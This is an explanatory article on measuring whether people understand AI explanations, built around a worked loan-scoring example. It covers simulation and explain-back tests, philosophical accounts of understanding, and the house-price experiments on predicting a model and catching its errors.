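# Measuring whether a person understood an AI explanation

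## What it means to test whether someone understood an AI's explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that even their builders cannot easily see why an input led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed ways to produce explanations, such as lists of the factors that influenced the output, coloured overlays on images, and short written justifications. A person can receive an explanation without understanding it, and only testing that person can show whether they understood. There are several kinds of test, and a person can pass one but fail another.

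The word "explanation" covers two things here. An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output or how it decides in general, such as a bank's letter telling a customer which factors led its software to refuse her a loan. An explanation given by an AI is an account a system gives of something other than itself, as when a program that has proved a theorem writes out why the theorem holds. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar, describes a talk in which Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI made a related distinction. He said that an explanation can show why a conclusion is valid without reflecting what the model did to reach it.

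This difference determines which answers count as correct. If the explanation is about a system, a correct answer matches what the system does, even if that isn't sensible. If the bank's software refuses people for a silly reason, a customer who has understood it will predict those refusals. Answers about the proof must instead match the mathematics, and a reader may understand the proof completely while knowing nothing about how the program found it.

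### Remembering, feeling and using

Recall is repeating the content of an explanation. Self-rated understanding is a person's report of how well they understood it, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Comprehension is the ability to apply the explanation to something it did not cover. This fits the view of some philosophers that understanding a thing means having certain abilities.

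Researchers use these words differently. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) reserves "comprehension" for knowing that something is so and "enabledness" for knowing how to do or decide something. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), a study of explanations of a game, scored the two separately, testing the first with questions about rules and strategy and the second with playing scenarios. The scenario questions had low internal consistency, at 0.49, against 0.65 for the questions about rules and strategy. This figure approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others. Applying an explanation may involve a wider mix of abilities than knowing its content, or the scenarios may have been too few or too mixed to measure it well.

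### A refused loan

Take a lender whose software marks every applicant from 0 to 10 on three factors, multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the results and lends to anyone who reaches 6. A high mark for debt means that the applicant owes little. Ana applies, the software refuses her, and the lender sends her this account:

| Factor | Weight | Ana's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
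| Income | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Time in current job | 0.2 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Total (pass mark 6) | | | 5.3 |

This is a simple feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Many attribution methods measure contributions relative to a reference point. Compared with an applicant who has 6 for everything and would just pass, Ana lost 1.5 points for her debts and gained 0.6 for her income and 0.2 for her job. When the input is an image, the parts are patches of the picture, and the software shows their scores as a heatmap, with colours laid over the picture.

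A recall question for Ana's letter would be "Which factor carries the most weight?" Someone who does not answer "debt" either didn't absorb the letter or has forgotten it, and will probably fail the harder questions for that reason. But a person can answer correctly without knowing what a weight does.

For a rating, people would say how strongly they agree, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I understand how the lender's software decides". The wording is adapted from the first statement of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a standard questionnaire that *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces in full. Its other seven statements cover qualities such as whether the explanation seems complete, detailed or useful. A rating has no wrong answer by itself, but comparing it with a score on another question can reveal overconfidence, as when someone strongly agrees and then gets the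 software's decisions wrong. Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both because people who misjudge their own understanding may use a system too much or too little. Ratings and scores can be only weakly related. Averaged across conditions in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), ratings correlated at no more than 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI.

To test prediction, the tester asks whether the software would lend to a new applicant, Ben, who has 8 for debt, 4 for income and 5 for time in his job. It would, because he scores 4.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 6.2 points. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the most prominent tests of understanding. A system's simulatability is how well people predict its outputs with the help of its explanations. Ben's marks make a good test because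 two likely misunderstandings both lead to the wrong answer. A person who ignores the weights and takes a plain average gets 5.7 and predicts a refusal, as does a person who assumes that lenders care most about income. The tester can therefore tell from a wrong answer that the person is not applying the rule, but not which mistake they made. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the tester changes a case the person has already seen, for example by asking what would happen if Ana's income mark rose to 10. Her total would reach 5.9, which is still a refusal.

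If people can still see Ana's letter when they make the prediction, the test measures whether they can read and apply it, rather than whether they learned anything from it, which requires taking the letter away. *CoAX* (2026) tested participants both ways. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study built on a credit decision much like Ana's, participants answered five questions about each of two new applicants without access to the system.

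An explain-back prompt would be, "Tell Ana in your own words why the software refused her, and what would have changed the outcome." A good answer mentions both her low mark for debt and the heavy weight debt carries. A person who writes that she earns too little is wrong, since income is her best mark, and the answer shows which false rule the person believes. However, someone has to grade the free-text answers, and graders differ in how they score them.

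In a planted-error test, the tester writes a faulty letter and asks whether anything is wrong with it. For example, Carl has 6 for debt, 9 for income and 8 for time in his job, and his letter says he was refused because of short employment. His total is 7.3, so the software should have lent to him. People who find no fault are accepting the reason because it sounds plausible, without checking it against the rule. The tester also has to include some correct letters, or a person who objects to every letter will get full marks.

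A transfer problem tests whether the person can apply the idea in a new setting. For example, a landlord scores tenants out of 10 on references (weight 0.6), income (0.3) and savings (0.1), with a pass mark of 7. The person is asked whether a tenant with 4 for references could get the flat if he had a better income and more savings. He could not, because even 10 for both would bring his total to only 6.4. Ana's letter contains nothing about landlords or about how a heavily weighted factor limits what the others can make up for. Someone who predicts Ben's loan correctly but fails this problem has probably learned the lender's numbers only as a procedure to follow.

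When the explanation is the program's proof instead of Ana's letter, questions about what the system will do next no longer apply, because the explanation isn't about the system. The other kinds of question still apply with little change.

Real questionnaires mix these items. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers understood a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups. Its nine questions gave 16% of the points to facts, 36% to simulation and 48% to explaining in one's own words. Six were open-ended, because a person can guess a multiple-choice answer or recognise one they could not have produced. The median score was 39.6% after a tutorial and 43.2% after three tasks on the dashboard, which took about 17 minutes on average. Most participants still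 correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, so success at the practical task was poor evidence that they understood the fairness measures behind it.

### What a score has to beat

A score means little unless we know what people would have scored without the explanation. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question about a loan and 20% on a question with five options. But people can score above chance without reading the explanation. If a lender's software refuses four applicants in five, a person who always predicts a refusal will be right 80% of the time.

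Participants can also score well by using what they already know. Most adults have some idea of who gets a loan, so when the software's decisions match common sense, they can predict them without using the explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes this problem in its own measure of prediction accuracy and adds five-option questions about how the model works and six-option questions about where it makes large errors.

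The usual remedy is a control group, which takes the same test without seeing the explanation. The difference between the two groups' results measures what the explanation contributed. Rong and colleagues urge researchers to include a control group, because a study that only compares one explanation with another can't show whether the better one is more useful than no explanation. *CoAX* had 335 participants, split between a control group and groups who saw one of two kinds of explanation. The study turned away 165 people who failed a comprehension check at the start, so the results describe people who could already follow the instructions and the display.

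### What researchers measure in practice

Most papers on explainable AI seem to contain no test on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 on the subject. They narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract contained both a word such as "human" or "user" and one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They set aside 16 as off topic and read the other 237, of which 128 reported some form of study with people. That is 54% of the papers they read and 0.7% of all those they found. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news page that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

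The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers by hand, and their search terms leave out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. They note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers matched the researchers' own reading on 88% of 25 spot checks. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For mainstream machine learning, one paper in ten is therefore a better guess than one in 140.

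A study can involve people without testing whether they understood the explanation. Suh and colleagues report that the evaluation in many of the 128 papers consisted of questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review for the American defence research agency DARPA, found few studies that looked directly at people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system works. Those that did relied on self-reports or on interviews after the experiment.

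Rong and colleagues looked only at papers that involved people, so their survey covers how researchers test explanations on people but not how often they do. They searched five years of nine conferences in human-computer interaction and AI for papers that matched both a term for explainable AI and a term for user studies, and kept 97 that used explanations and assessed them with human subjects. They classified 22 of the 97 as measuring people's perceived understanding of the model and 25 as testing understanding with a task. Nine papers did both, so 13 measured only perceived understanding. The choice of measure matters because, across the survey, explanations tended to raise perceived understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

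Studies in medicine rely even more on participants' own ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) started with 13,860 records gathered from five databases in May 2024. It kept 82 healthcare papers that had a user study, a real AI model and suitable participants, among other criteria. Of these, 33 measured understanding. Seventeen did so only through self-report, and just two used questionnaires to find out how participants pictured the system.

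The review's appendix quotes the items, and many that its authors count as measures of understanding are statements to agree with, such as "I understand what the system is thinking" or "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret". One study asked participants to name the three factors that had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, which tests recall only if the results are out of sight, because otherwise participants can read off the answer. Another had people rate the statement "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient". A tester could have shown them another patient and asked for a prediction, as with Ben's loan. That study did check understanding another way, by comparing the factors participants believed to be important with those that were important in the model.

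## Philosophical accounts of understanding and the tests they imply

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a boy who comes home to find that his house has burned down. The fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes it. Since the chief is a reliable source, the boy seems to know why his house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why it happened. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* pairs this case with one from another philosopher, Alison Hills. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that someone learns from a trustworthy authority that it is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have nothing to say when asked about eating fish, or animals that live in better conditions.

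People who read an AI explanation and simply believe it are in much the same position. A reader of Ana's letter can know, on the lender's authority, that she was denied the loan because of her debts. A recall question won't distinguish this reader from one who understands the decision.

Grimm thinks the boy may understand more than Pritchard allows. The boy might only accept the chief's sentence and repeat it to his friends. But if he also sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little, though the chief understands far more. Grimm compares him to a cook who knows that the onion is making her eyes water, and not the time of day or the colour of her shirt. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also say which other vegetables would have the same effect. If only the chemist understood, we could ask why chemistry is deep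 enough and physics isn't required, and most everyday understanding would no longer count as understanding.

If understanding comes in degrees, a test of it needs a criterion for what counts as better understanding. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) presents a formal logic with numbered levels of understanding why something is so, and a way to express that one person understands it better than another. Whoever applies the logic must choose what makes a level more demanding, for example more specific explanations or explanations that hold under more changes of circumstance. Researchers who report that one group understood an AI system better than another have also chosen a criterion, whether or not they state it.

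### What a person who understands can do

Hills holds that understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) lists three of them: following an explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Explain-back tests the second, and a transfer problem such as the landlord's tests the third. Some of the transfer cases should lack the feature the explanation relies on, as in Hills's question about better farms. If eating meat is wrong because of suffering, the verdict may be different for a farm without suffering.

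*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* contains the objection that the list is too narrow for moral understanding, since it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that abilities of this kind are part of understanding but denies that they amount to practical know-how, because ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities. A tester does not have to decide whether Sullivan is right, since the test items would be the same either way.

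Philosophers often say that a person who understands something "grasps" it. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, describes this as the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system will lead, or fail to lead, to a change in another. He compares it to grasping a system of levers by moving one and watching what happens to the rest. When a woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills, an onlooker who understands why can say what would have happened with a harder knock, or with none. This is the reasoning behind counterfactual simulation. Grimm's words "or fail to lead" are a reason to include changes that make no difference. For example, being married would not have helped Ana, because the software looks only at debt, income and time in the job. A reader who says it would have helped is using a theory of lending from elsewhere.

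On Henk de Regt's criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Applied to the loan, the test would be a question to answer at a glance, such as whether Ana would gain more from an extra point for debt or an extra point for income. Someone who has only learned to multiply and add would have to work out both totals. However, a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a person who has to calculate may still find the theory intelligible. The criterion also depends on context. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) argue that the theories that meet it can change over time, so a later generation may find a theory intelligible that an earlier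 one did not. By the same reasoning, a test score depends on both the explanation and the readers tested, and other readers may do better or worse with the same explanation.

Kareem Khalifa argues that a good account of how we know explanations already covers whatever matters philosophically about scientific understanding. According to Speith and colleagues, the ability he associates with understanding is evaluating competing explanations. A test of this ability would offer two explanations of the lender's software, one that it rejects applicants for low income and one that it rejects them for heavy debts. It would then describe Ben, who got his loan with 8 for debt and only 4 for income. A person who understands should see that Ben's loan counts against the income explanation. An applicant with top marks for everything would be useless for this test, because both explanations predict a loan.

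Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, describes understanding as a mental capacity to manipulate one's own representation of a thing. Nobody can observe this capacity directly, but Wilkenfeld adds that practical effects determine which representations count. A tester could therefore have people alter the rule itself, whereas the earlier what-if questions altered only the applicant. If the lender swapped the weights for debt and income, for example, Ana would score 0.9 + 4.0 + 1.4 = 6.3 and get her loan. A person who can apply the rule only as it was printed in the letter will struggle with this question.

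### When the explanation is partly false

All these tests need an answer key, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true. Physicists explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, with a model in which molecules are points with no long-range attraction, although real molecules have size and do attract one another. Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that science can't do without them. Páez applies her idea to AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). He argues that nobody can explain many black-box models in a way that is true in the traditional sense, because a particular decision can't be traced through the network's hidden layers. In his view, simplified stand-ins for the model can still give people indirect access to facts about it, and their inaccuracy doesn't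 count against them.

Other philosophers, whom Páez describes as "moderate factivists", allow peripheral errors in an explanation but require its central statements to be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that a model with literally untrue assumptions can still yield true explanations. On their view, explaining means answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and a false model may yield correct answers to many of them. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt argues against requiring truth by pointing out that scientists have often gained understanding from theories and models that seem highly unrealistic or even fictional.

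Grimm tests the view that truth doesn't matter to understanding with the example of a visiting shaman who sees a cup of coffee spill and believes he willed it. People have humoured him for years, so his belief is reasonable given his evidence. He can even answer what-if questions, saying that the cup would have stayed upright if he had not willed it to spill. Grimm calls this subjective understanding, which requires only that the story fit the rest of what a person believes. Objective understanding also requires the story to be more or less correct. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) similarly proposes judging a person's understanding on two independent scales, accuracy and ability. This seems the most useful position for testing, because a test can then score the shaman's fluent answers separately from his false theory.

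Suppose the lender sends customers a simplified letter saying that its software lends to anyone with at least 6 for debt and refuses everyone else. This is false, but it gives the right answer for Ana, Ben and Carl. It agrees with the real rule in 1,072 of the 1,331 possible combinations of whole marks from 0 to 10, or about 81%. Dora has 5 for debt, 9 for income and 8 for time in her job. According to the letter she should be refused, but she scores 6.8 and the software lends to her. If she then fails to repay, the software was wrong about her. A question about Dora therefore has three possible answer keys: the letter, the software's rule, and whether she actually repays.

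If the letter is the answer key, the test measures only whether people absorbed the letter. The choice between the other two keys depends on whether people are supposed to understand the software or the world. A historian can understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning things give off a special substance, without believing it. Similarly, "it will lend to Dora" is a correct answer about the software even if lending to her is a mistake. If the aim is to learn about credit risk from the software, the person should notice the software's error. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system may need both kinds of understanding, so the tester should ask separately what diagnosis the system will give and what the patient has. Cases in which the system is wrong are especially informative, because a person can't predict the system's output in those cases by knowing the right answer.

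The dispute over idealisation matters most in explain-back. Both sides can mark a prediction about Dora against what the software does. But if a person writes that the software looks only at debts, someone who requires the central statements to be true will fail the answer, while someone who follows Elgin may accept it as good enough for a customer. Grimm's treatment of the gas model suggests then asking the person where the explanation stops working. Physicists accept that model with the qualification that it supposes molecules are points, so a person who has understood a simplified explanation should also have some idea of its limits.

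### Six clusters of abilities

Speith and colleagues propose describing understanding in explainable AI through abilities that researchers can test, rather than searching for a definition. They sort these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with software that ranks job applicants.

The least demanding cluster is recognising, which means seeing what a piece of information stands for. A hiring manager must see that the output puts an applicant named April in tenth place. A layperson shown an unlabelled heatmap can fail even at this. Assessing is judging when an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate. Background knowledge is sometimes enough, as when an image classifier labels a person a gorilla, but judging whether a ranking is fair may require information about how the software produced it. Predicting is anticipating what the system will do. A careers adviser who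 has seen many applications succeed and fail may do this well without knowing how the system works.

Intervening requires reasoning in the opposite direction, from a desired result back to the change that would produce it. April might rewrite her application to include information she knows is influential, while a developer might alter the software. Explaining requires a person to put causes or workings into words. Speith and colleagues place it on the same level as intervening because a person may know what to change without being able to say why, or may explain the software well but lack the technical skill to alter it. Designing, the highest level, is the ability to specify a system's parts and how they fit together so that the whole meets its requirements. Training a deep neural network doesn't count as designing, since the person who trains it need not know how it works.

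Researchers had tested most of these abilities before anyone sorted them this way. In one study that Speith and colleagues cite, participants worked out the output of a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a branching series of questions, and identified which values would have to change to alter the result. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing. They draw the clusters as a pyramid but warn that having a higher ability does not guarantee having the ones below it. A person with no knowledge of the field may be able to explain how an output came about and still be unable to judge whether it was appropriate. The higher abilities are also not always more useful. If April wants to know whether the software treated her unfairly, she needs to be able to assess its decision. If she wants to get an interview next time, she needs to be able to intervene.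 She doesn't need to be able to design such a system for either purpose.

Buschmeier uses two types of understanding instead of six clusters. These are "comprehension" (knowing that) and "enabledness" (knowing how), and either can be shallow or deep. A person can have one without the other. A self-taught programmer may reliably write the condition that stops a loop but be unable to justify it, and native speakers of English choose correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating" without being able to say why. Explain-back alone would underrate the programmer and the speakers, and a practical task alone would not reveal what they can't explain.

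The table applies each account to the lender. The questions are illustrations and don't come from the philosophers themselves.

| Account | Question for the reader of Ana's letter | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | Why did the software refuse Ana, in your own words? Does the same reasoning settle the landlord's case? | The reader took the reason on trust and can't use it elsewhere |
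| Grimm | Would a better job record have got her the loan? Would being married? | The reader can't see what the refusal depended on |
| de Regt | Without calculating, would a point for debt or a point for income help her more? | Little by itself, since some people understand by calculating |
| Khalifa | Which account of the software does Ben's loan count against? | The reader can't tell the right explanation from a plausible rival |
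| Wilkenfeld | What would happen to Ana if the weights for debt and income changed places? | The reader can apply the rule but not rework it |
| Buschmeier | What does the letter say about weights? What should Ana do before she applies again? | The reader lacks either the facts or the know-how, depending on the question |
| Speith and colleagues | Whatever task the reader will actually face | The reader lacks that ability but may have others |

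### Ability by rote or by luck

The main objection to all such tests is that people can show an ability without understanding anything. Someone can parrot an explanation or, if the software has only two outputs, guess the right one. Speith and colleagues reply that in these cases the ability was never there, because parroting isn't explaining and a lucky guess isn't a prediction. This reply has some merit, but used too freely it would make the theory impossible to refute, because whenever someone passed a test without understanding, a defender could say that they hadn't really had the ability.

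Their practical advice is stronger. It is to ask people to reformulate the explanation and to make predictions across a range of altered cases. Using many cases guards against lucky guesses, since a person who guesses at random has an even chance of being right about one loan but only about a one in a thousand chance of being right about ten. It is less effective against shortcuts. Always predicting a refusal is right for 67% of the combinations of marks, and the false rule in the simplified letter is right even more often. An experiment with heatmaps found that people can also predict well but misdescribe the rule. The best protection against rote learning is to change the setting. Buschmeier argues that memorised steps can give a person some ability but can't produce deep enabledness, because that includes using a skill flexibly in new contexts.

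Another kind of luck concerns where the understanding came from. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a history book that is entirely accurate, but only by accident. Grimm supposes that someone wrote it as a joke, without any research. A reader learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains partly because of their horsemanship. Kvanvig says that this reader understands, while Pritchard denies that invented facts can give understanding, even when they turn out to be true. No comprehension test could settle the matter, because a test measures what a person can do now, and this reader would give the same answers as someone who had read a properly researched book.

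Outside help also makes understanding hard to judge. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) describe Bob, who can't explain or recognise safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. They suggest describing his understanding in relation to that aid. For a tester, this means reporting whether people had the explanation in front of them. They also point out that whoever judges understanding can be wrong. A person who can't tell English from French might watch a language model handle French and conclude that it understands English. Graders of explain-back answers can make a similar mistake if they misunderstand the system's rule.

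Understanding can also be present when the ability is missing. Explaining takes language, so a person who writes poorly may fail an explain-back test on something they understand. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, and that to someone with a more demanding theory they can only be "fallible proxies", signs that understanding is probably there. This claim is easier to defend than a definition. If understanding were defined as predicting correctly, a person who predicted well and explained badly would count as having understood. If prediction and explanation are both treated as evidence, the bad explanation is a reason to test further, perhaps by letting the person answer aloud or by choosing new cases where the rule they described and the real rule give different predictions.

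Krishnan, a more radical critic, would stop trying to define understanding and directly pursue what people want from it, such as fair decisions. Speith and colleagues reply that software can meet every technical standard of fairness without the people it ranks being able to tell, so April would still need to be able to assess her own rejection.

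## The house-price experiments: predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a system's outputs can also tell when those outputs are wrong, measuring both abilities in the same people. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

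Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a pricing model. Everyone saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The facts a model uses are its features. One version of the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and another used all eight. Some participants saw the model's workings, with the weight of each feature on the screen, while others saw only a closed box. This made four versions, and a further group had no model. The researchers fitted the two models so that they gave the same rounded prices for ordinary flats, which meant that the four groups differed only in how the model looked. The two-feature model was:

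price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

### The trial and its measures

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model began with ten practice flats, for which they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and estimated what the flat had sold for.

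One of these flats had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives $1,015,000, which the screen showed as $1.0 million, and the flat had sold for $925,000. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will say $800,000 and, after seeing its price, settles on an estimate of $900,000. Write *m* for the model's price, *g* for the guess at the model's price, *e* for the participant's own estimate and *a* for the actual price. The three measures are then:

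- **Simulation error**, |*m* − *g*|, is $200,000. A small value means that the person predicts the model well.
- **Deviation**, |*m* − *e*|, is $100,000. A small value means that the person follows the model closely.
- **Prediction error**, |*a* − *e*|, is $25,000. A small value means that the person judges the flat well.

Participants did better to follow the model on the first ten flats, because it was more accurate than they were. The last two flats had unusual layouts that the model badly overpriced, so a large deviation from its price was better. One was a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented this flat, so it had no actual price. The other was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature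 model priced it at $1,190,000. The researchers chose flats that exposed a weakness the model already had, whereas researchers in later studies planted bugs in their models.

### What happened

These are the averages for the ten ordinary flats, from the version of the paper published in 2021:

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, workings shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
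| Eight features, workings shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices. But those who saw all eight weights were the worst, so showing the workings helped only when they were short. Even the best group was off by $132,000 on average, although they could have calculated the model's price almost exactly with a little arithmetic from the weights on the screen. The score therefore partly reflects how much calculation people were willing to do for a flat payment of $2.50.

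Predicting the model better did not lead people to follow it more. Participants deviated about as much from the two-feature model with visible workings as from the eight-feature model with hidden ones. Deviating made them somewhat less accurate, since the two-feature model's own errors on the ten flats average about $178,000, well below the prediction error of any group. Participants shown the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely.

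The group that was best at predicting the model's prices also corrected its mistake on the three-bathroom flat the least. The model priced the flat at $1.5 million, and this group, which saw the workings of the two-feature model, gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The other three groups' averages were between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Across both feature counts, people who saw the model's workings stayed significantly closer to the wrong price than people whose model had hidden workings. On the two-bathroom flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. But people who saw the workings made larger errors in estimating the flat's actual price than those with hidden workings, and people with no model did better than either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not committed to a direction in advance, but their intuition had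 been that seeing the workings would help people catch mistakes.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people. The pattern was the same. For the three-bathroom flat, which the model now priced at $150,000, the group with the simple visible formula gave an average of $146,000. The difference in confidence did not reappear.

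### Was it information overload?

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before they had heard of the model. They then saw the model's price for each flat and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's price. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 when the model's price is $1 million scores 0.5, and someone who adopts the model's price scores 1. The average was 0.64 for the two-feature model with visible workings and 0.60 for the eight-feature model with hidden workings, which is not a significant difference. This time, people with visible workings were no worse at correcting the model on the unusual flats.

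Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One was information overload, by which they meant that a crowded display draws attention away from the odd layout, not that it strains memory. People in the third experiment had already looked at every flat without the model. The other was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess at the model's price while making their own estimate. People who knew the formula had correctly guessed the model's price, which was too high. People who couldn't see the model's workings had wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower.

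In the first experiment, the people shown two weights were the most easily misled by the three-bathroom flat. If the amount of information on the screen were the only cause, the people shown eight weights should have been the most easily misled. Anchoring explains the result better than overload alone, because the people shown two weights had made the most accurate guesses.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. It included two unusual flats, the one described earlier and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. For these flats, half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and that they should take it into account.

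| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Workings shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Workings hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Workings hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

People who could see the model's workings again corrected it less when they weren't warned, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation either. The two groups no longer differed significantly when people were given the warning.

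We would expect this if the workings had distracted people from the layout. But the warning both directed people's attention to the layout and told them to allow for what they saw. Someone might have noticed the third bathroom and accepted the price anyway, because "$350,000 per bathroom" looked like a good reason for it. The warning would have changed that person's estimate too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how participants were thinking, so overload remains a plausible explanation that nobody has shown directly.

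People may also skip explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but analysis of the data showed this was wrong. Skipping alone can't account for the house-price result, though, because people who ignored the workings should have done about as well as people who never saw them.

A small experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) supports the idea that mistakes need to be easy to see. Its 31 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation highlighted in blue where the AI's route went over a wall than when it stopped at that point. The highlight showed people the mistake itself, whereas the warning about bathrooms only pointed out an unusual case and left them to work out what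 was wrong with the price.

### Knowing a rule and knowing where it fails

Participants need to know the model's rule to predict its output, and they also need to know about flats to catch its mistakes. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that an explanation reveals nothing about the right answer beyond what the model already contains, so people have to compare it with what they know themselves. The formula shows that the model adds $350,000 for a third bathroom, but participants have to judge whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a small one-bedroom flat.

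The visible weights could have helped with that judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom flat after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Participants saw the same weights, but they were trying to price a flat rather than find a weakness in the model, and on average they did not use the weights this way.

Learning the model's rule may even have made the model's mistakes harder to see. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave a first estimate of each flat's price before seeing the model's. Those who had seen the simple formula on earlier flats gave first estimates closer to the model's price than other participants did, probably because they had begun to use the model's weights themselves. That is useful for ordinary flats, but someone who has adopted the model's weight for bathrooms has less reason to object when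 the model overprices a flat with three bathrooms.

A prediction score is therefore poor evidence that someone can supervise a system. A test of supervision needs to include model errors for people to catch and, as with the faulty loan letters, correct cases to rule out general distrust. Distrust doesn't explain the results here, since people who couldn't see the model's workings followed it on ordinary flats at least as closely as people who could. As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note, someone who corrects a price may still not know why the model got it wrong.

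### Later evidence

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) also tested both abilities with house prices but found the opposite pattern. Its 236 participants received no explanation or one of three kinds, including counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to price it €50,000 lower. Some counterfactuals gave a single value for each feature and others gave a range. While the AI's price was in view, people who saw ranges estimated the true price better than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the study's adjusted scale. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the AI's price before seeing it or any explanation for that house, and no group did significantly better than another.

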